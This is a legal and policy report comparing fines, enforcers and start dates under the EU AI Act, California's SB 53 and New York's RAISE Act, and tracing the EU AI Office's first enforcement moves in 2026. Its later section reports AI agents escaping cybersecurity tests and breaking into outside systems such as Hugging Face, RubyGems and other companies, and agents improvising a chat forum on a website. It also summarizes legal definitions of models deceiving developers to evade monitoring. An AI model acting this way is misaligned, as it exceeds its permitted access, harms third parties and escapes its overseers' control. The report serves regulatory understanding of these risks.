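# Penalties, enforcers and start dates of the EU, Californian and New York frontier AI laws

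## What the three laws require, whom they cover and when their sanctions begin

The European Union, California and New York each have a law on the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Under each law, a company that neglects its duties can be penalized, but the maximum penalties differ widely. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, a court can order at most $1 million per violation. In New York, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

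Turnover here means a company's total revenue in its preceding financial year, so the EU cap grows with the company, while the American caps do not. For a developer with €10 billion of turnover, the EU cap is €300 million. To reach a similar total, California would have to prove about three hundred separate violations and persuade a court to impose the maximum penalty for each.

The EU law is the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V sets out the duties of model developers, while other parts of the act ban some uses of AI and regulate others as high-risk. California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education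 (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act close to SB 53, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains, so the two state laws share most of their wording.

### Coverage

All three laws sort models by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. This number is a rough measure of what a model can do, but it is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

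The AI Act has two tiers. The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* (2025) describes as a model of significant generality that can perform many distinct tasks and fit into many other products. The Commission's guidelines set a working threshold of more than 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) in training, plus the ability to generate language, according to the Commission announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The upper tier begins at 10^25 operations, above which a model is presumed under Article 51 to carry "systemic risk" and its maker, whom the Act calls the provider, takes on extra safety duties. Neither tier has a revenue test, so a provider with hardly any turnover still faces the €15 million cap.

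California and New York set a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company that has begun training a model and intends to pass 10^26 is already a frontier developer. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's extra duties but not under either state law.

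Both states also define a *large* frontier developer as one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year, and their civil penalties apply only to these developers. A start-up with little revenue that trained a model past 10^26 operations would still have to publish a report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but if it did neither, the attorney general could not collect a civil penalty from it under either act. A small laboratory inside a rich corporate group is not exempt, because its affiliates' revenue counts. A company that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027.

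New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. The location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether the act applies (National Law Review, 2026).

The 10^26 figure may change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell in advance that the definitions cover it and whether outsiders can verify this.

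### Duties

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), a provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Providers may show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document from July 2025.

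Companies must also cooperate with the regulator and can be fined if they don't. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the Act's fining clause, lists four grounds for a fine: infringing the Act's rules; failing to answer a formal request for information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer; refusing to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation; and failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, which in serious cases can mean withdrawing the model from the market. The Commission can therefore fine a company for a misleading answer alone, without showing that any model was unsafe.

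SB 53's central requirement is that a large frontier developer write and publish its own "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its model weights (the numerical parameters that hold what a model has learned). The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. According to the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological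 or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The developer must then comply with its own framework, and California can punish breaches of it. This makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable, but a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be punished for breaking, and the act sets no safety standard of its own.

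A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which for large developers includes a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

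The definition of a critical safety incident is again narrower than the phrase suggests. Three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened: unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The theft of a model's weights therefore doesn't count if nobody is hurt. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

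New York's act repeats these definitions and duties almost word for word, with a few changes that make it stricter. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred, so they cannot wait for their own investigations to finish. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas a Californian one has to describe how the developer "approaches" it. Large frontier developers must also register. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the program's costs. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's Department of Financial Services,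 runs the program. New York's act is weaker in one respect, because it has no counterpart to SB 53's protections for whistleblowers.

Neither state act contains a clause like the EU's that would let an official demand access to a model and evaluate it.

### Fines and civil penalties

The EU and American sanctions differ in how they are imposed as well as in size. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider without a judge's prior approval. It investigates through its AI Office, the department that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Before setting a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, give it an opportunity to reply, and find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that objects has to bring the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

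A civil penalty is a sum that a court orders a company to pay to the state without a criminal conviction. In both California and New York, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, must file a civil action and prove the violation, and the penalty depends on the violation's severity. The company owes nothing until the court rules for the state or the company settles. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports but cannot penalize anyone over them. Unlike the European penalty clause, the two states' clauses do not require intent or negligence.

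New York has one sanction that works more like a European fine. DIGIT may itself levy $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, if a large developer fails to file its disclosure statement or files false information and does not correct it. A full year of failure comes to $365,000.

Private citizens cannot sue for any of these penalties. New York's act rules out a private right of action, and in California only the attorney general may bring the case. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can, however, sue under SB 53's whistleblower provisions. Both acts leave other state laws in force, so their caps do not limit what a developer might owe under those laws.

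The main terms compare as follows.

| Law | Enforcer | Cap | Start of duties | Start of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market before that date, 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
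| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general, in court; DIGIT for failures to register | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failures to register | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

### Calendar

The EU is the only one of the three where sanctions began later than duties. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act's chapters on general-purpose models and on penalties applied from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", the clause on fines. That clause took effect on the Act's general start date a year later. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, but Wilson Sonsini confirm that it did not move the dates for general-purpose models. SB 53 has no stated start date and took effect on the 1 January after its signing. New York's first version was due to start 90 days after becoming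 law, but the amendments set a fixed date instead.

- 2 August 2025: The EU duties begin for general-purpose models that reach the market from this day on. The Commission cannot yet fine anyone for breaching them.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect in California, duties and civil penalties together.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains its power to fine providers of general-purpose models, along with its formal powers to request information, evaluate models and require corrective measures.
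- 10 November 2026: New York opens the online portal through which large frontier developers must register, as reported in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).
- 1 January 2027: The RAISE Act takes effect, duties and penalties together. It is also the deadline for registration.
- 2 August 2027: Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this day, under the transitional rule in *Article 111*.

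Until August 2027 the Commission cannot fine a provider for missing documentation on a model that was on sale in June 2025, for example, even though it has had the power to fine since August 2026. How much this matters depends on how long the older models stay in use. Developers tend to replace their leading models quickly, so the exempt group probably includes few of the most capable ones. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models still benefit from the transition and to document their reasoning.

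## European Union: fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models. It covers any provider that offers such a model in the EU, including American companies, as Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, stresses in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission investigative powers, and a regulation it adopted in July 2026 sets out the procedure.

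### The cap

The cap is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The fixed sum can be harsh for companies below that level. For one with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15 percent of a year's revenue. For many breaches involving AI systems, the Act limits smaller companies' fines to whichever figure is lower, but Article 101, which covers models, has no such rule.

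The article leaves open two points that could matter in a large case. The first is which year counts as the "preceding financial year" for measuring turnover. The natural reading is the year before the Commission's decision. If so, a company whose revenue doubles every year would face a cap four times as high after a two-year case as at the start. The second is whether the provider's turnover includes its parent company's revenue. This makes little difference to a standalone developer but could make a very large one to a developer inside a bigger group. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, assumes that the parent's revenue counts, since he calculates Google's cap from the revenue of its parent, Alphabet.

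Christoph also compares the cap with those in two older EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows up to 6 percent. He wrongly gives a lower cap of 1 percent or €7.5 million for providers that fail to answer information requests or deny access to a model. Article 101 sets the same cap for every ground for a fine. The lower figures match Article 99, which deals with AI systems.

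### The four grounds

Every ground requires intent or negligence, but the Act defines neither term. Negligence ordinarily means failing to take the care the situation required, which is much easier to prove than a deliberate breach. The largest developers would probably struggle to argue that they misunderstood their duties, because they have had the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice since 2025, and many of them have since discussed their compliance with the AI Office.

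The broadest ground for a fine is a breach of the Act's rules for model providers, most of which are in Articles 53 to 55. Article 53 sets out the duties of every provider, Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative within the EU, and Article 55 adds safety duties for models with systemic risk. To fine a company for a breach, the Commission has to show what the duty required and how the company fell short, which may be difficult where the duty is as general as "mitigate systemic risks".

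The other three grounds concern a provider's cooperation with the Commission in answering information requests, responding to requested measures and giving access to its models. These grounds are likely to be easier to prove, because the Commission can compare an answer with internal documents it obtains later, and a missed deadline is simple to show. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but under Article 91 the company stays fully responsible for what they send.

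### How the Commission sets the amount

Article 101 gives no formula for calculating fines. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and respect the principles of proportionality and appropriateness. The fine must also be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". These aims can conflict, because a fine in proportion to a late document might be too small to deter a very rich company, while one large enough to deter it might look excessive to a court.

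The Commission must also take into account the commitments that a provider has made in the Code of Practice or in a formal settlement under Article 93. The clause does not specify that commitments lower the fine, although people usually describe it as credit for signing the Code. A company that signed and kept its commitments has a good argument for a reduction. If it signed and then ignored them, the Commission could use the same clause to treat the broken commitments as a sign of negligence, though no decision has yet tested this.

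Signing the Code can also affect whether the Commission opens a case. Under its guidelines, the Commission will place more trust in signatories, as Christoph explains, while companies that have not signed can expect more information requests and will have to provide more detail. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta is therefore more likely to face formal questions, and it would have no Code commitments to cite if the Commission fined it.

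Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which build up for each day a company refuses to comply, in its sentence on how to set the amount. But the article lets the Commission impose only fines and sets no daily rate, so the phrase seems to have no effect for models. If a provider kept refusing after a fine, the Commission would probably have to bring another case.

### Documents, evaluations and corrective measures

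The Commission can question a provider, examine its model, and request changes before it considers a fine.

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request the documentation that the provider must keep, plus any additional information it needs to assess compliance. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a bad answer. The scientific panel, whose independent experts advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request but must give adequate reasons. The AI Office sent its first formal requests at the end of August 2026.

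An evaluation goes further than a request for information, because the Commission no longer has to rely on what the company tells it. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation to check compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after the scientific panel has sent a formal alert. Only the compliance check requires the Commission to ask for information first. In both cases the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work.

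Article 92 mentions access through APIs (the interfaces that let other software use a model) and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can also ask for the model's weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with it. The Commission can demand the same levels of access as the provider's own employees. It can also require the provider to turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, since a company that could see the tests might adjust its model to pass them. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may set minimum requirements for speed and capacity.

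The regulation also protects the provider. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and commit to confidentiality. A provider can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

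If the European Commission finds a problem, *Article 93* lets it request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54; reduce a risk, where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU; or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The compliance clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra safety duties, so the Commission may have to spend time and expertise on an evaluation before it can request a specific safety fix.

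Providers can be fined for ignoring a request for these measures. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behavior, without the Commission finding that they broke the law. He thinks early, public settlements could produce results without years of litigation, but warns that accepting vague assurances would show providers that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

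The Commission can therefore change a company's behavior without fining it. It can also fine a company for breaching a duty without first requesting a measure, because Article 101 does not require it to use its powers in a particular order.

### Why withdrawal may cost more than a fine

A fine is a single payment with a known maximum, whereas withdrawing a model from the EU market stops the company from earning money from it there for as long as the withdrawal lasts. It also gives the company's customers a reason to move to a competitor.

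If a model's EU sales make up a share *s* of its provider's worldwide turnover and are steady through the year, the sales lost by withdrawing it from the EU would exceed the maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover after roughly 365 × 0.03 ÷ *s* days. That is about 55 days if *s* is 20 percent and about 110 days if it is 10 percent. The real figures would be somewhat longer, because the provider saves money by not running the model and some customers may switch to its other models. However, most fines are likely to be below the maximum, and lost sales would exceed a smaller fine sooner.

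For a provider that makes only 1 percent of its turnover in the EU, however, it would take three years of lost EU sales after a withdrawal to equal the maximum fine. Because the cap is based on worldwide turnover, a fine can hurt such a company even though a withdrawal hardly would. A company could also leave the EU market to avoid further demands, and the threat of withdrawal would then no longer put pressure on it.

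In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data-protection company Veeam, predicts that corrective orders will outnumber major fines in the first year, as he believes happened under the GDPR. He argues that having to stop using a system until it complies could disrupt a business more than a one-time penalty. He gives no data, and Veeam sells compliance-related products, but the calculation above supports his argument for any developer with substantial European sales.

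Withdrawal is also easier to justify in law than a fine in one respect, because Article 93 does not require intent or negligence, only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could ask a careful company to withdraw a dangerous model even if it had no ground to fine the company.

The July 2026 regulation lets the Commission order "interim measures" before it opens a formal case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only prima facie evidence of an infringement (evidence that is convincing at first sight). This may be its strongest power over models, but its legal basis is open to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 do not mention interim measures, and Article 101 empowers the Commission to adopt only "detailed arrangements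 and procedural safeguards" for fining cases. A provider could argue that an order to stop selling a model is much more than a procedural arrangement. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for ignoring such an order, because the ground for fining companies that ignore measures covers only measures requested under Article 93.

Many European businesses build their products on a few models from a few providers, so suddenly withdrawing one would harm companies that did nothing wrong. The Commission will therefore probably reserve withdrawal for serious cases, and a threat it rarely carries out will deter companies less than the calculation implies.

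### From investigation to court

A case can start in several ways. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 89, a company that has built its product on someone else's model can file a complaint against the model's provider. Employees and contractors can report problems anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, which does not cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security.

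The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers only when dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If the AI Office pursues a fine, the procedure under the July 2026 regulation is as follows.

1. The Commission opens proceedings. It can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before this point, so it may already have most of its evidence.
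2. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, which set out what it believes the provider did wrong.
3. The provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full documents, and they may not pass them on to the provider.
4. The provider replies in writing within a period that the Commission sets, which must be at least 21 days. The reply can run to 50 pages, not counting annexes with evidence. The provider can request more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.
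5. The Commission either adopts a decision imposing a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider gave it misleading information or broke a binding commitment.
6. The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, so it can replace the Commission's figure with its own and does not have to defer to the Commission's view of what is proportionate. This makes it important for the Commission to explain its first fines carefully, since the Act has no formula it could cite to defend them. The Court can also increase a fine, which gives a company some reason to hesitate before challenging a small one.

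The regulation sets no deadline for the procedure other than a limitation period. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it ends. Each step in the investigation, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten. For example, if a provider fails to publish a summary of its training data until 1 March 2027, the Commission can fine it until March 2032. A request for information in June 2029 would move the deadline to June 2034, and later steps could extend it to March 2037 at the latest. Time spent in court does not count. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

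A provider therefore cannot outlast an investigation by delaying it. The long period also leaves the Commission under little pressure to decide quickly, and a fine that arrives years later may concern a model the company has already replaced. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened its first cases under the Digital Services Act within months of August 2023, when the duties for large platforms began, but that none led to a fine in the first year.

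According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained its power to fine.

### Why the fines began a year after the duties

The fines came later because Article 113 makes an exception for Article 101, while the rest of Chapter XII, on penalties, applied from August 2025. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces the current text of Article 113. Several published summaries incorrectly give August 2025 as the date from which the Commission could fine model providers.

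Articles 91 to 93 took effect in August 2026 for a different reason. They belong to Chapter IX, on market surveillance, which has no start date of its own and so follows the Act's general one. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the Commission therefore could not even formally demand documents from a provider.

The confusion extended to the Commission's own guidelines, which gave 2 August 2025 as the start of the rules on enforcement and penalties. The law firm Simmons & Simmons noted this in March 2025 in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) and argued that the text of the Act did not support the date. The Commission's later statements are consistent with the firm's reading.

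The firm also uses recital 179 of the Act's preamble to explain the staggered dates. The EU wanted its authorities in place before enforcement began and wanted member states to have time to write their own penalty rules. The delay also gave the AI Office a year in which model providers had duties but could not be fined. The office used that year to collect information and discuss with providers how they assess and reduce systemic risks.

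It is unclear whether the Commission can fine a company for what it did during that year. If a breach began in, say, November 2025 and continued past 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine the company at least for the later part. If the breach ended in June 2026, it took place while the duty existed but before the Commission had the power to fine. The July 2026 regulation does not address this question, and no court has decided it. The company would probably argue that nobody should face a penalty that did not apply at the time of the act, and the Commission would answer that the duty and the size of the possible fine had been public since 2024.

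### Older models and the Digital Omnibus

Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 do not have to comply with Chapter V until August 2027. Unlike the delay in the fines, this transition postpones the duties themselves.

The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change these dates, the exception for Article 101 or the transition for older models. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, less than a week before the Commission's new powers began.

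The Omnibus gives providers of AI systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial, if the systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. This transition is separate from the one for older models and does not change the duties of model providers.

### The 7 percent fines for prohibited practices

Article 99 of the AI Act sets a maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for practices that Article 5 bans. Many summaries of the Act quote this 7 percent figure, but it concerns AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot or an image generator, and not the models underneath them. A developer therefore cannot receive a 7 percent fine for failing to assess the risks of its model.

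The distinction used to be clearer in practice, because national authorities enforced most of the rules on systems while the Commission supervised models. The Omnibus has now given the AI Office sole responsibility for any system built by the same company, or corporate group, as the general-purpose model inside it, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. Some areas remain with national authorities, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and certain regulated products.

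For these systems, the AI Office itself can impose the fines in Article 99, so a company's maximum fine can depend on which part of its technology caused the problem.

| Subject | Clause | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four grounds concerning a general-purpose model | Article 101 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Prohibited practice by an AI system | Article 99(3) | 7% of turnover or €35 million |
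| Other breaches by a system under the AI Office | Article 99(4) | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information about such a system | Article 99(5) | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Continued refusal to comply, for such a system | Article 75c | 5% of average daily turnover, per day |

For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies to each fine. Daily penalties are available here, unlike under Article 101. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, they could reach about €1.4 million a day, which would add up to 3 percent of annual turnover after 219 days.

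The new bans in the Omnibus could expose more model developers to the 7 percent cap. From 2 December 2026, Article 5 prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems where such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The developer of a general image generator with weak safeguards could therefore face a fine more than twice the maximum the Commission could impose over the model itself.

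The AI Office also has broader powers to investigate systems than models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices during an inspection, although national law may require a judge's approval. The rules on models do not provide for such inspections. If the AI Office finds a breach, it can charge the company for the investigation. It may use the information it collects in an investigation only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes could include a case about the model behind the system. Under the Omnibus, the authorities must take into account any fines already imposed on the same provider for the same conduct, so that the total remains proportionate.

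This adds to the AI Office's work. The Omnibus requires that the office receive adequate resources but doesn't set an amount. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The procedure for cases about systems is unfinished. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft from October 2026 that resembles the July regulation on models. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limitation period, up to a maximum of ten years, and companies would see the AI Office's file only through outside advisers.

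## The AI Office's first use of its powers, August to December 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them about three weeks later, when it sent formal requests for information to AI companies in several parts of the world. In October it began an inquiry into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and in early November it sent both companies more questions. By early December it had not publicly moved beyond asking questions.

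### The incidents that came first

AI agents are programs in which a model takes a series of actions by itself, such as running code or logging in to websites. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three other organizations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems.

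Officials said at a 31 July briefing that both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". Soares reported that week that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, had complained that Europe had responded with "silence".

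These incidents happened before 2 August, during the year when the duties applied but the fines did not. Whether the Commission can fine conduct from that year is unsettled. That question does not arise for a misleading answer to a request sent after 2 August.

### What the August requests asked

The requests dealt with security and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect those models online and at their physical sites. Virkkunen said the main concern was to stop people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders,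 and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Many developers had published very little or nothing about their data.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv gives the same number for the copyright questions alone. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties under Article 55. This may explain the difference, since the larger group would then have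 received the general questions and a smaller group both kinds.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen said that some providers had not received a request because the AI Office had been in close contact with them for months. In some cases, a formal request therefore meant that the company had not cooperated informally, and not necessarily that the Commission suspected it of a serious breach.

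In November, Virkkunen went further and described the use of external experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models but does not specify that outsiders must do it. The Code of Practice includes commitments on external evaluation, so her reading is easier to apply to a company that signed the Code than to Meta, which did not.

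Mätzler found the AI Office very cooperative before August. He thinks the requests show that the office now expects providers to have finished their preparations, which include checking whether their models carry systemic risk, writing the documentation and appointing a representative in the EU. His firm sells representation to these companies, so it has some interest in describing the requests as demanding, but his account fits what the Commission asked.

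### The date and legal form of the requests

Mätzler dates the requests to Monday 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, gives 29 August. An AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), says the Commission announced them on 1 September.

The requests must have gone out before either of the later dates, because Virkkunen told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, and Borak reported the spokesman's confirmation the same day. Mätzler's date is therefore the most likely. Virkkunen also wrote about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which may be the source of the later date.

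According to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that when the AI Office supervises AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. The AI Office can also make a request by formal decision, which is stricter.

Articles 91 and 101 do not draw this distinction for models, and Article 101 lists failure to answer as a ground for a fine without mentioning a second request. However, Euractiv describes a two-step procedure. Companies are legally required to provide the information, but if one does not reply, the Commission can send a new request, and the company then risks a fine for not replying.

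The title and Euractiv's description suggest that the August requests were simple requests, not binding decisions. A company that ignored one probably did not face an immediate fine, but a misleading answer could have led to one. The difference has not mattered so far for the largest developers, which had replied by November, according to Virkkunen.

### The incidents OpenAI did not report

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In early September, the Commission publicly urged developers to take this duty seriously. A few days later, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information,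 and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack, but not another case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum.

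Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident, but the spokesperson confirmed only that OpenAI had not done so. OpenAI had to report the incident only if it was "serious", and Euractiv notes that the Act does not make that threshold entirely clear. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, because it reported what seems to be its worst incident and left out the others. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

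The RubyGems incident took place in May, before the Commission had the power to fine, but OpenAI had still not reported it in September. In a case about the missing report, the Commission could argue that the failure to report continued past 2 August, when that power began. It would still have to prove that the duty to report applied and that OpenAI was at least negligent, and the vague threshold makes both harder to prove.

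### The October inquiry and the November questions

Google disclosed on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the AI Office's scientific panel and told its members about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organizations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site.

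Virkkunen confirmed at the International AI Summit in Dublin that an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic had begun. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations.

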